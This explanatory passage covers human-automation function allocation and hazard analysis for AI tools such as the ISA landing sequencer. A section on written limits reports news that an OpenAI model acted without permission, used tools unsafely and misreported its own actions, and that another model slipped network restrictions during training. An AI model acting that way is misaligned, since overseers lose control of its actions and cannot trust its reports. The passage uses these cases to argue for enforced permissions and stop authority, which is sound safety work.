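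Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Measuring Human-Automation Function Allocation*, include these mismatches among eight problems that analysts can measure before anyone builds the system. Another is incoherence, where the allocation scatters related work between people and machines. Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a Georgia Tech report for NASA, applies such measures to a simulated airliner descending to land. The simulation compared four ways of dividing the work between the pilot and the automation:

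| Allocation | Functions the automation performs but the pilot answers for | Share of functions held entirely by one party | Average pilot actions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 67% | 543 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 71% | 544 |
| Mixed | 1 | 67% | 902 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 76% | 773 |

In the highly automated version, the automation followed the descent path, moved from one waypoint to the next and received messages from air traffic control. The pilot was responsible for all three tasks, and so had to confirm the target altitude, target speed, next waypoint and messages. Most of the pilot's remaining work was monitoring.

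The mixed version required the most work from the pilot, who managed the descent while the automation managed the route over the ground. The pilot therefore had to operate one system and monitor the other. The highly automated version had the same low coherence score but far fewer actions, so the score alone does not explain the difference in workload. The score also depends on how the analyst groups the functions, which makes it more useful for prompting a search for awkward splits than for predicting workload.

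Johnson concludes that automation changed the nature of the pilot's work without reducing the total. The change in the nature of the work is well supported. The claim that the total did not fall is based on the lack of a statistically significant difference between 773 and 543 actions, but that is a drop of about 30%, and the results varied a lot between runs.

When the simulation limited how many actions the pilot could handle at once, the pilot dropped monitoring first. This result partly reflects the modellers' decision to give most monitoring a low priority. That decision is still realistic, since a busy controller will probably answer a pilot on the radio before double-checking the strips. A safeguard that depends on hidden monitoring may therefore disappear in heavy traffic.

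Ijtsma and colleagues simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, using 25 different divisions of authority and responsibility between the crews and a controller. The total demands on each party depended more on who was responsible than on who had authority. This follows partly from the model, in which the responsible party checks every action the other takes, whereas real people check only some. Still, the result suggests that giving a task to a machine will save less work than expected if the responsibility stays where it was.

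The designer can deal with a mismatch by giving the person more authority, for example by letting the controller correct one of ISA's landing times. Another option is to shift responsibility to someone else. Johnson assumes that pilots are not responsible for basic autopilot functions, such as holding a heading, if the autopilot is certified for them. In practice, the manufacturer would then have to be responsible. If neither change is possible, the person still has to monitor the system, and the designer should list monitoring as a task and allow time for it.

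### Who answers for ISA's advice

Stroeve and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind when they assessed ISA. They noted that the controller may be liable for an incident that follows a bad ISA advisory, but that nobody had defined the responsibilities of the system's developers. They identified responsibility and liability as the two areas where ISA's performance might still be unacceptable.

Part of the evidence came from an interview with a director of the air traffic organisation that helped develop ISA. The interviewer asked 40 questions, many about a hypothetical runway near-collision that had reached the news. The director said the safety director would lead the response. The organisation would relieve the controller, suspend ISA while specialists checked it, and save its logs. Traffic would resume quickly, but probably at lower capacity.

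The director also said that the organisation chart clearly set out responsibilities for AI, up to executive level. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about developers, because a chart can cover an organisation's own managers and leave out the people who build or maintain the software. The organisation doesn't use AI in operations yet, so the answers describe what it expects to do. Stroeve and colleagues say that a real assessment would also examine documents such as crisis plans and job descriptions.

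They then consider four kinds of accident, in what they call a speculative analysis. Two should be fairly straightforward for a court. In one, the AI makes a serious error that the controller can't override. In the other, the controller makes a serious error without using the AI. The harder cases are when the controller follows bad advice from the AI or ignores good advice. The controller could be liable in both, because he or she remains in command at level 2A.

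The controller can make a mistake by trusting ISA or by overruling it, and may discover the mistake only when the aircraft get too close. In the earlier example of the 25-second error, nothing on the strips showed that the predicted landing time was doubtful. An investigator who knows the true landing time can easily say that the controller should have questioned the prediction.

Aviation's partial defence against such hindsight is *just culture*, the principle that organisations should not punish people for honest mistakes. If another controller would probably have done the same, it is unfair to blame the one on duty. Stroeve and colleagues point out that anyone would come to rely on a tool that is nearly always right, especially if managers raise traffic levels because the tool works well. They would also consider a clumsy display, misleading explanations and poor training when deciding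 liability.

They recommend testing these arguments in mock legal cases before a real accident happens. A design team can do a simpler version with the role table. For each result the controller answers for, the team asks what the controller could have seen at the time and what they could still have done. If the answer is "nothing", the team has to change the design or give the responsibility to someone else.

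### Written limits and technical permissions

ISA's authority has a physical limit because it controls only the display. An AI agent that can send messages, run programs and change settings may have no such limit. A procedure can require the agent to ask before making a change, but the agent receives that rule as text and may not follow it every time.

Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company dropped a release planned for October 2026 after the model failed to meet its standards in internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Both reports draw on a *Wall Street Journal* article and give no failure rates, so they don't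 show how common these problems were. But a plant manager wouldn't need a failure rate to decide that a written instruction is too weak to be the only safeguard on an agent that can operate a valve.

Technical permissions limit what an agent can do even when it ignores its instructions. Suppose a power plant uses an agent to plan maintenance. The agent's account lets it read sensor data and draft work orders, but the work-order system accepts a final order only from a named engineer with a separate login. If the agent tried to issue an order itself, it would get an error message. The engineer should also check the work-order system's log instead of relying on the agent's summary, since an agent that exceeds its authority may also misreport what it did.

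However, permissions can have gaps. Mint describes another OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline during training but reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. So somebody also needs the authority to stop an agent, a quick way to do so, and a duty to respond to the alarm. Permissions also don't ensure that an allowed action is sensible. The maintenance agent could still draft a bad order that a tired engineer approves.

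An agent that stops to ask for permission at every step is safer in one respect, but each question takes up some of its supervisor's time. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at finishing difficult tasks, and that OpenAI found it hard to balance this persistence against staying within limits.

### Supervising several machines

The time adds up quickly when one person supervises several machines. In an invented example, each machine needs 3 minutes of help in every 30. Six machines then need

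6 × 3 = 18 minutes in every 30,

or 60% of the person's time. That seems to leave a comfortable margin, but two machines may need help at once. Each machine needs help 10% of the time, so while the person is helping one, the chance that at least one of the other five also needs help is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%,

if their needs are independent.

Robotics researchers often estimate how many machines one person can handle with a formula called *fan-out*:

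fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. With a neglect time of 27 minutes and an interaction time of 3 minutes, the formula gives 27 / 3 + 1 = 10 machines per person. But ten machines would take up all 30 minutes, leaving no time for a difficult problem or a break.

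| Machines | Share of the person's time | Chance that another machine needs help while the person is busy with one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 19% |
| 6 | 60% | 41% |
| 10 | 100% | 61% |

Fan-out is therefore an upper limit that a team could reach only if the machines needed help strictly one after another. A manager who used it to set staffing levels would leave machines waiting much of the time.

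The calculation also leaves out the time a person needs to understand a new situation. If this adds one minute each time, every machine needs 4 minutes in 30. Six machines would then take up 80% of the person's time, the chance of another needing help would rise to about 51%, and fan-out would fall to 26 / 4 + 1 = 7.5.

The most dangerous assumption is that machines will need help independently of one another. Six machines running the same software may all have trouble in the same unusual wind, leaving one person with six problems when the calculation predicted one or two. The team therefore needs to decide what each machine does while it waits for help. A delivery robot can usually stop on the pavement for ten minutes, but an aircraft on its final approach can't. If waiting is unsafe, the person has to supervise fewer machines or have a colleague ready to help.

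The figures also cover only machines that ask for help or visibly need it. The person has to catch a machine that goes wrong without any sign by monitoring, and in the first example has 12 minutes left for this in every half hour, or two minutes per machine. If the safety argument depends on closer monitoring than that, the role fails the workload test even though the person is counted as idle 40% of the time.

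### Whether people lose their skills

A person can have the authority and the time to overrule a machine but lack the skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors lost skill at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced.

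The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Loss of skill is one explanation, but the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes between the periods could also explain the result. The total number of colonoscopies in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more rushed. The patients may also have differed in ways other than age and sex.

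The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before AI was introduced. This suggests that something other than a loss of unaided skill may have lowered detection in the second period, although doctors who had become less careful might do worse with AI too. Three months is a short time for experts to forget how to recognise an adenoma. They may instead have searched less thoroughly when the AI was off, which would be just as bad for the patient but easier to correct.

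The study gives a good reason to measure people's unaided performance before introducing AI, because nobody can reconstruct that baseline later. A tower could ask controllers to estimate landing times in the simulator before it introduces ISA, then repeat the exercise with the same traffic every few months.

### Designing a role that keeps skills in use

Zinsli and colleagues try to prevent skill loss earlier, while the AI's functions are still a list on paper. Their role-design step starts from the as-is table of today's work. The team adds two rows for possible AI functions, one for functions that support a person and one for functions that automate a subtask completely. Having both rows makes the team consider support before it settles on automation. The team then describes what would be left for the person and rates the result for knowledge and learning:

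| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The person rarely uses the knowledge the subtask requires | The person uses it occasionally, at irregular intervals | The person uses it continuously and reinforces it regularly |
| Learning | The person gains too little experience to learn from it | The person gains experience and may form new ideas, but rarely tests them | The person gains experience, reflects on it, and can test improvements in practice |

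If the ratings are poor, the team changes the AI's functions and rates the role again. The team designs the interface only once the role is acceptable, because even a good interface can't make an impossible role workable.

In the example of a fictitious heating company, the first proposal is for the AI to analyse the project data and write the system requirements, which an employee then checks. The employee would no longer learn enough about the building to tell whether the requirements were right. Planning the system, the next subtask, would also suffer because it requires the same knowledge. For planning, the proposal is that the employee suggests several systems and predicts how well each would work, and the AI then lists evidence for and against them. This arrangement is acceptable because the employee has to think before seeing the evidence and can then learn from it.

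The final design gives the employee no AI support for analysing project data. This protects the employee's knowledge, but the company wanted AI partly because it had too many old quotations for anyone to use. A supportive function might have been a better compromise, such as having the AI find five similar projects and leave the employee to work out what they mean for the new building.

An analyst might rate the controller's knowledge and learning in estimating landing times as high today, and as low or medium once ISA supplies the estimates. Letting the controller choose an order before seeing ISA's would improve both ratings, if there is time. However, the ratings are only as good as the analyst's judgement, because the anchors don't define "occasionally" or specify how much practice a controller needs to stay competent.

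Stroeve and colleagues report that the director named preventing skill fade as the most pressing research need, and that controllers suggested using ISA only some of the time. The assessment recommends refresher training and occasional work without ISA. Practice in light traffic won't prepare controllers for an ISA failure at peak time, but switching the tool off at peak time removes it when it is most useful. Controllers can avoid both problems by practicing with busy traffic in a simulator.

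New controllers have no existing skill to refresh, and if they use ISA from their first day, they may never learn to sequence traffic well enough to judge its advice. The tower could require trainees to reach a set standard without ISA before they work with it.

*Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans* (Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more radical change for highly autonomous systems. People would direct many small AI systems, each with a purpose and method they can follow, instead of supervising one large system they don't understand. The analyst looks for suitable units by working up from the bottom of a hierarchical task analysis. In railway control, "identify trains affected by the disruption" at a given place and time would make a good unit, because a controller can see what information it needs and check the result. "Select the best rerouting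 strategy" would be a poor one, because it hides several trade-offs the controller should make.

This would keep controllers practising the decisions that matter most. It would also give them more units to direct, so a role that maintains their skills could still overload them. Dettling and colleagues include manageability among their criteria, but they have not yet built or tested a system of this kind.

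### The Tempe crash

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how a role that looks adequate on paper can fail in practice. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. An automated driving system was controlling the car, with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

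The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, it was too late to prevent it. The operator had been looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes.

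Uber had previously put two people in each test car, but it cut this to one some months before the crash. With two, one could watch the road while the other dealt with the computer. The remaining operator had to do all of the following:

- watch the road and the car's behaviour
- take over if the automated system failed
- monitor diagnostic messages on a screen in the dashboard
- tag events for engineers to review later.

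The last two tasks took the operator's eyes off the road, which the first two required her to watch. She had full authority to take control by braking or turning the wheel, but she could use it only if she saw the danger within a few seconds. Uber's setup also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking and driver-alertness monitoring whenever the computer was driving. Uber had therefore removed the second person as well as two technical safeguards, one of which might have detected that the operator wasn't paying attention.

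The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Both findings are reasonable. The operator chose to look at her phone, but Uber had designed a job in which someone sat alone for long periods watching a system that usually needed no help.

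A second operator might not have prevented the crash, because that person could have been looking at the computer at the wrong moment. But the driver would have had no reason to look at the diagnostic screen, and a colleague in the next seat would have made it harder to use a phone. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and began monitoring their attention in real time.

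## Finding how the shared work can fail

The operator in Tempe had to watch the road while reading a screen that took her eyes off it. A team could have found this conflict on paper by going through her tasks and asking what would happen if she did each one late or not at all. Much of hazard analysis consists of asking questions like these about each step listed in the task description.

Analysts apply the methods to different parts of that description. They usually apply SHERPA to the operations at the bottom of an HTA and HAZOP to the time steps of an OSD. In paired-loop analysis, they look at the points where information passes between a person and a machine, and in STPA they start from who controls what. Few projects need all four methods, but each can reveal failures that the others tend to miss.

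### Start with the whole system

Before choosing a method, the team has to decide how much of the system to analyse. Adelard's report for the nuclear regulator recommends considering the whole system around the AI before analysing the hazards of the AI component. That includes the operators and connected equipment, as well as the training data, outside suppliers and the people who approve the system for use.

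Without a complete specification of the AI, nobody can list all the ways it might fail. Adelard also considers it infeasible at present to make an AI component as reliable as conventional software. The team therefore has to ask what would happen if the AI were wrong for any reason, and most of those consequences would occur outside the AI.

ISA shows how far a team can get without opening up the model (this is an illustration). ISA suggests an order for at most three aircraft, so it can only ever produce

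3 × 2 × 1 = 6 different orders.

The team can take each order and ask what would prevent a collision if it were wrong. In the strongest version Adelard describes, the team shows that the system stays safe whatever the AI produces. The team can't show this for ISA, because a wrong order is harmless only if the gaps happen to be large enough or the controller doesn't follow it. But the team would learn on the first day how much safety depends on the controller. Adelard adds that harmless outputs are not enough to justify using an AI, since a random number generator could pass the same test.

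Adelard suggests describing the system from several viewpoints before looking for hazards, including its architecture, its supply chain, and the tasks and roles of the people in it. If the controllers who guide aircraft towards Alicante started using different approach speeds, ISA's training exercises would no longer match the real traffic, although nothing on the tower's screens would have changed. An analyst who studied only the tower would probably miss this, but tracing where the training data came from would give them a good chance of spotting it.

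A wide boundary also takes longer to analyse, and the team still has to examine the AI itself eventually, because safeguards have to suit the errors it makes. Adelard's advice is only about the order of work, and it is based on reasoning about how AI differs from other software, not on a comparison of projects. Adelard lists a set of guidewords for AI problems among the research still to be done.

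### HAZOP

A *HAZOP* (hazard and operability study) is a structured brainstorming session in which a team applies short guidewords to each step of a process. Chemical engineers developed it for pipes and vessels, but it also works for people's tasks. According to Stroeve and colleagues, it requires:

- a team that includes a chair, a secretary, a system designer, an engineer, an operator and a human factors specialist
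- a description of the process, such as an OSD
- guidewords, such as "not done", "more of", "less of", "as well as", "later than" and "other than"
- property words for the guidewords to act on, such as pressure for a pipe, or information and communication for a person
- a form with columns for the step, deviation, cause, consequence, indication, system defence and recommendations.

The chair reads out a step and a guideword, and the team decides whether that deviation could happen. For example, "later than" applied to "the controller becomes aware of the new order" might mean that the controller notices only after clearing KLM321. If the team finds this credible, the secretary fills in the rest of the row, including what would show that something had gone wrong (the "indication" column) and what already prevents or limits the harm (the "system defence" column).

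ISA's HAZOP took place in Madrid between two rounds of simulator trials. The six participants were a chair, a secretary, three controllers who had used ISA in the simulator, and ISA's product owner, who was also a tower supervisor. They agreed not to reveal afterwards who had said what. They went through an ordinary change of sequence, a change of shift, and a go-around that forces a complete reordering. They spent most of the time on the ordinary change of sequence because it would happen most often.

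Stroeve and colleagues publish two of the resulting entries, shortened here. Both concern the moment when BAW412 appears to be approaching too fast.

| | "Not done" | "Other than" |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | ISA fails to detect that BAW412 is catching up | ISA reports a catch-up that isn't happening |
| Display | No blinking, no change | Activates |
| Causes | Software fault, ISA unavailable, lost radar data, algorithm failure, aircraft not reporting its altitude | Software fault, poor models of aircraft performance, inadequate or biased data |
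| Consequences | Unsafe landing sequence; loss of trust; stress if the controller notices late | Unnecessary resequencing; possibly a dangerous sequence; loss of trust; more radio traffic; complacency; time lost in finding the error |
| Existing safeguards | Controller notices the speed; crew notices it during landing checks | Controller can take control of the sequence |
| Recommendations | Test whether controllers detect ISA's errors; don't rely on ISA completely; consider the difference between indicated speed and ground speed | Consider a short delay before resequencing and a way to accept or reject it; analyse the causes of false alarms; train controllers to spot them and recover |

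The team judged a false alarm to be more serious than a missed catch-up. If ISA misses a catch-up, controllers reorder the aircraft as they do today, though perhaps a little late if they have come to rely on ISA. A false alarm would damage controllers' and pilots' trust more, and it could lead to a more dangerous sequence and perhaps a go-around.

It may seem odd that a false alarm could be dangerous, since it only puts BAW412 ahead of a departure that could safely have gone first. The danger lies partly in the lost time. In the earlier invented example, a departure needed the next arrival to be at least 130 seconds away. Suppose BAW412 is 145 seconds away at its normal speed when ISA wrongly reports that it is too fast. The controller spends 20 seconds working out that ISA is mistaken, then clears KLM321 as originally planned. BAW412 is now

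145 − 20 = 125 seconds away,

and the gap really is too small. The controller was right to reject the alarm but could no longer safely act on that judgement.

The ranking makes sense for a tower that has just started using ISA, because a missed catch-up leaves the controller no worse off than before, while a false alarm creates a new problem. It may not hold for a tower that has used ISA for years, because controllers who have stopped looking for fast arrivals would be slower to notice one that ISA missed. Stroeve and colleagues write that the team did not think the missed catch-up had a safety consequence, but the published entry lists an unsafe landing sequence. The entry is the better guide for deciding what to test.

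The listed safeguards also need a closer look. "Controller can take control of the sequence" helps only if the controller knows that the alarm is false, and the entry includes no way to find this out. The crew's landing checks are a weak defence against a missed catch-up caused by a tailwind, because the aircraft would cover the ground faster than usual while the airspeed indicator showed a normal approach speed. This may be why the team recommended considering the difference between airspeed and ground speed.

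The team used the guideword "more than" to consider heavy traffic that sets off one new sequence after another. Under "as well as", it considered a crew declaring a medical emergency or a fuel shortage during a resequencing, and under "less than", a tired or complacent controller. It applied "not done" to the pilots too, who might not follow the new sequence. These findings contributed to changes to the display and to controllers' training.

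### What ISA's HAZOP left out

The team examined only what ISA shows and how the controller reacts. No data scientists took part, so the team didn't work through how ISA collects its data, calculates landing times and sequences, or generates explanations. It did consider that the outputs might be wrong. Kirwan and colleagues had recommended in 2024 that such reviews include at least one of the AI's developers.

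The entry for the missed catch-up lists lost radar data as a cause, but the controllers in the room may not have known what ISA does when the data stop. ISA might remove the aircraft from the sequence, leave its last predicted time on display, or keep calculating from old positions. The controller would probably notice a missing aircraft, but a predicted time based on old data would look normal. A developer could probably have told the team which of these would happen, letting them fill in the "indication" column with more confidence.

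A HAZOP team also usually considers one deviation at a time, so it may overlook two small problems that are dangerous only together, such as a slightly wrong landing time and a crew that is slow to line up. And it can review only the scenarios someone has chosen. ISA's developers partly dealt with this by using SHELL, a model that divides a work system into software (including procedures), hardware, environment and liveware (people). Each of the four scenarios that Kirwan and colleagues worked through with OSDs came from one of these headings. For instance, the broken display connection came from "hardware" and the unannounced flying-school aircraft from "environment".

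After a day of thinking about ISA's errors, the controllers and the product owner felt that they could compensate for its failures and keep traffic safe. That is encouraging for the project, but it is only a prediction, and a controller in the middle of a shift may not be expecting an error.

### SHERPA

*SHERPA* (Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), which David Embrey published in 1986, gives the analyst a fixed list of errors to look for in each type of operation. The analyst classifies each operation at the bottom of an HTA as an action, a check, a retrieval of information, a communication or a selection, then works through the list for that type. The errors for a check include omitting it, doing only part of it, doing it at the wrong time and checking the wrong thing. For each credible error, the analyst records the consequence, any later step that could correct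 the error, a rough likelihood and a remedy.

The entry below is an illustration for one of the tasks that ISA would create.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Operation | Decide whether ISA's new order makes sense |
| Type | Check |
| Error | Check omitted, because the controller is talking to a pilot while the strips blink |
| Consequence | Controller clears the next aircraft from an order that nobody has checked |
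| Recovery | Possibly the next look at the radar (operation 1.1) |
| Likelihood | Medium (a guess) |
| Critical? | Yes |
| Remedy | Keep the change marked until the controller has dealt with it |

The recovery entry is the most useful one here. In the runway breakdown, the controller checks that the runway is free (operation 3.1) before giving any clearance. This check doesn't catch the error, because the runway is free. The danger is an aircraft still in the air, which only the radar or a look out of the window would reveal.

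A SHERPA analysis can be long, but one trained analyst can do much of it alone. The method works best for errors within a single operation. The controller and ISA could each do their own part correctly and still cause trouble through bad timing. Because the table has a separate row for each operation, the analyst has no obvious place to record that problem.

Human Reliability proposes extending SHERPA to AI. The HTA would list the AI's steps alongside people's, as in the valve example, and the analyst would look for three kinds of failure:

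- failures of the AI, such as invented facts, wrong calculations and biased training data
- failures between people and the AI, such as relying on it too much, misunderstanding what it is currently doing, or being unable to take over
- failures of design, such as a rigid system that forces people into unsafe workarounds.

Dominic Furniss, who wrote the proposal, recalls hearing about an AI system that was asked to find patterns in incident reports. It returned hundreds of "glass-related" incidents, but the reports only mentioned equipment with glass parts. An analyst would put this under failures of the AI. In the valve example, the second heading would cover an operator who thinks the AI is only giving advice when it is already adjusting the valve.

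Under the proposal, analysts judging how likely an error is would also consider how often the system needs a person to act, whether a partial failure of the AI would be obvious, and whether staff can talk openly about how they really work.

This is a sensible checklist, but Human Reliability has published no completed analysis to show how well it works. Some of the failures don't fit SHERPA's format. Loss of skill, for instance, develops over months and affects many operations. Entering it in one row of the table would understate it, and entering it in every row would make the table unreadable. It may be better to keep a separate list of slow changes and review it once a year.

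### Paired-loop analysis

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) presents a method that focuses mainly on errors that arise between a person and a machine. "Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier stage of a project. The method builds on earlier research that described a person and a machine as two linked loops. The person and the machine each observe the situation, interpret it ("orient"), decide and act, possibly at very different speeds.

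The analysis has five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the activity, with separate lanes for the person and the machine.
2. Mark every point where information crosses from one lane to the other.
3. Apply a general list of failures to each crossing.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures in terms of the actual system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

For the third step, Larwood and colleagues suggest looking at each crossing through two "lenses". Under *human intent*, the analyst asks whether the person uses the output as the designer intended, or misuses, abuses or ignores it. Under *machine behaviour*, the analyst asks six questions about the output. The right-hand column below applies these questions to ISA as an example.

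| Property | General question | For ISA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? | How often is the predicted landing time within ten seconds of the real one? |
| Bias | Do the bad outputs follow a pattern? | Are the predictions usually too late for one type of aircraft? |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? | Does replaying the same traffic produce the same order? |
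| Stability | Can a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? | Can a difference of one second reverse the order? |
| Uncertainty | How does the system handle and report confidence? | What should the controller see when ISA's prediction is doubtful? |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design? | What happens in an unusual wind? |

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on a fictional airport whose AI recommends changes to the runway schedule. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a busy controller missed a chance to land it sooner. In the fictional version, an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, the controller and the AI each work out where to fit it in, and the controller decides which plan to use.

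In their published analysis, Larwood and colleagues concentrate on the moment when the controller sees the AI's recommendation. They find that the recommended order might keep changing, or that the controller might not understand it or might take too long to do so. They then trace these failures forward to their effects. After several confusing recommendations, one controller may start ignoring the AI, including when it is right, while another may follow a recommendation without understanding it. Tracing the failures back, they find possible causes in unusual data and in an algorithm that overreacts to small changes.

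A rough calculation shows how bad the second cause could be for a tool like ISA. Suppose the gap between two arrivals is exactly the minimum that a departure needs. The software recalculates the gap every five seconds, with a small random error each time, so the result is equally likely to be just above or just below the minimum. Each new result then has a one-in-two chance of reversing the order, which gives

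12 recalculations × 1/2 = 6 reversals a minute.

Successive errors in a real system would probably be similar, so there would be fewer reversals, but even two a minute would be distracting. Every prediction in this example could be accurate to within a second, so testing accuracy alone would miss the problem.

Larwood and colleagues mention *hysteresis* as a remedy. This means using separate thresholds for switching and switching back, as in the earlier traffic example. The software could put the arrival first as soon as the gap fell below the minimum, but move the departure back ahead only once the gap exceeded the minimum by 15 seconds. This would stop most of the reversals and err on the safe side, though it would hold a few departures unnecessarily.

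The method's strength is that the analyst has to look at each crossing from both sides. But Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for tracing failures, and they haven't compared their results with those of a HAZOP. The published extract also lists no failures for information going from the controller to the machine. That direction matters for ISA because a click on KLM321 could mean that the controller has rejected the new order or hasn't noticed it.

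### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (*STPA*) treats accidents as failures of control. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it because accidents in complex systems can happen even when every part works as designed. Stroeve and colleagues suggest adding it to their methods, but they did not apply it to ISA, so what follows is an illustration.

The team first states the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For a runway, a loss would be a collision, and a hazard would be two aircraft too close together. The team then draws the *control structure*, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback they receive:

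| Controlled by | What is controlled | Means of control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower controller | Aircraft | Clearances and instructions by radio | Radar, window, pilots' replies |
| ISA | Order on the strips | Changes to the display | Aircraft data, controller's clicks |
| Tower controller | ISA | Clicking on a strip, switching ISA off | The display |

Next, the team considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The action here is ISA's proposal to put BAW412 ahead of KLM321.

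| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Not providing the action causes a hazard | BAW412 is too fast but the old order stays on the strips, so the controller clears KLM321 into a gap that is too small |
| Providing the action causes a hazard | BAW412 is not too fast. The controller holds KLM321, then tries to fit it into a smaller gap before the next arrival |
| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The order changes just after KLM321 has received its take-off clearance, and the controller has to decide whether to stop it |
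| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The blinking ends while the controller is dealing with a pilot, who later reads out the new order without knowing that it has changed |

Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could happen. ISA has no access to the radio, so it registers a clearance when the controller clicks on the aircraft's strip. If a busy controller clears KLM321 by radio and clicks four seconds later, ISA's data will show the aircraft as still waiting during those four seconds. A new order could appear in that time, even with the model, the optimiser, the radio and the controller all working normally.

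A requirement that ISA must never change the order of an aircraft that has been cleared for take-off would not be enough, because ISA could not meet it during those four seconds. The designers would also need a procedure in which the controller clicks before speaking, or some other way for ISA to detect the clearance.

A team can start STPA with a rough control structure, before anyone has built a prototype. But STPA doesn't give the likelihood of the problems it finds, so the team needs another way to decide which matter most. It also treats the learned model as a single component, so the team can show that a wrong landing time is dangerous but needs tests to find out which aircraft or winds produce one.

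Some analysts would treat ISA's proposals as feedback to the controller instead of control actions, because a proposal isn't a command. They should still find the same problems when they ask why the controller might give an unsafe clearance. The team has to use one approach throughout, or it may analyse some problems twice and overlook others.

### Why human error probabilities are hard to assign

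None of these methods tells the team how often a controller would actually miss one of ISA's errors. Safety studies in industries such as nuclear power often get such figures from *human reliability analysis* (HRA), which estimates the probability that a person will fail at a critical task. The analyst typically starts from a standard value for that type of task and adjusts it for the conditions. With invented figures, a standard error probability of 0.01, multiplied by 5 for time pressure and by 0.5 for a good display, gives

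0.01 × 5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or one failure in 40 attempts.

Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, question whether human reliability analysis works when AI is involved. Existing methods have set categories for tasks and conditions, and their standard values were not derived with AI in mind. An analyst could include the AI under the quality of the display, the complexity of the task or the operator's training, but there would be no established multiplier for working with an AI that has given correct advice for the past six months.

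The person's task also changes with time. As people come to rely on an AI, they may react more slowly and become less likely to step in, until their control is only nominal. Skogstad and colleagues describe the extreme case as "99.9999% boredom and 0.0001% not realizing you should have taken control". A single probability can't represent this gradual change, and analysts may be too optimistic about tasks that almost never require a person to act. AI can also affect reliability indirectly, by changing staffing, status and workplace culture.

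Some of these problems would be smaller if the AI never changed. Skogstad and colleagues assume that an AI must go on learning to reach its full potential, which would quickly make any analysis out of date. ISA doesn't learn during operation, but its controllers do. In an invented example, ISA changes the order 30 times in a busy hour, or 3,000 times in 100 hours:

| | ISA's errors in 100 busy hours | Share the controller catches | Errors missed |
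|---|---|---|---|
| First month, 0.5% of changes wrong | 15 | 60% | 6 |
| A year later, same model | 15 | 30% | 10.5 |
| After retraining, 0.25% of changes wrong | 7.5 | 30% | 5.25 |

The number of missed errors rises by three quarters in the first year even though ISA doesn't change. Retraining then halves ISA's error rate, but the tower ends up only slightly safer than in the first month. An analyst who used the first month's 60% throughout would expect only three missed errors with the new model.

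A more basic problem, according to Adelard, is that HRA needs clear criteria for success and failure, but for many AI systems nobody can say exactly what the right output would have been. If experts disagree about whether ISA's order was a good one, they can't agree on whether the controller was wrong to reject it. Adelard also warns against using an AI's own confidence score as a probability in reliability calculations, since the score is at best an approximation.

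HRA has remained in use through big changes in technology before. Analysts still use figures from a method published in 1983 for nuclear control rooms, even in other industries. Skogstad and colleagues accept that existing methods could still be applied to AI, but think it may be time to move to dynamic methods, which simulate how a person's performance changes as events unfold. These could represent growing reliance on ISA, but would need data on how quickly that reliance grows.

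Until such data exist, an analyst can turn the calculation round. Suppose the tower decides that it can tolerate 5 missed errors in 100 busy hours. With 15 errors to catch, controllers would have to catch at least

1 − 5/15 ≈ 67%.

The team then only has to judge whether controllers can stay above 67% after years of working with ISA. If that seems doubtful, the team should add another safeguard instead of arguing over whether the true probability is 50% or 60%.

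### Which method to use at each stage

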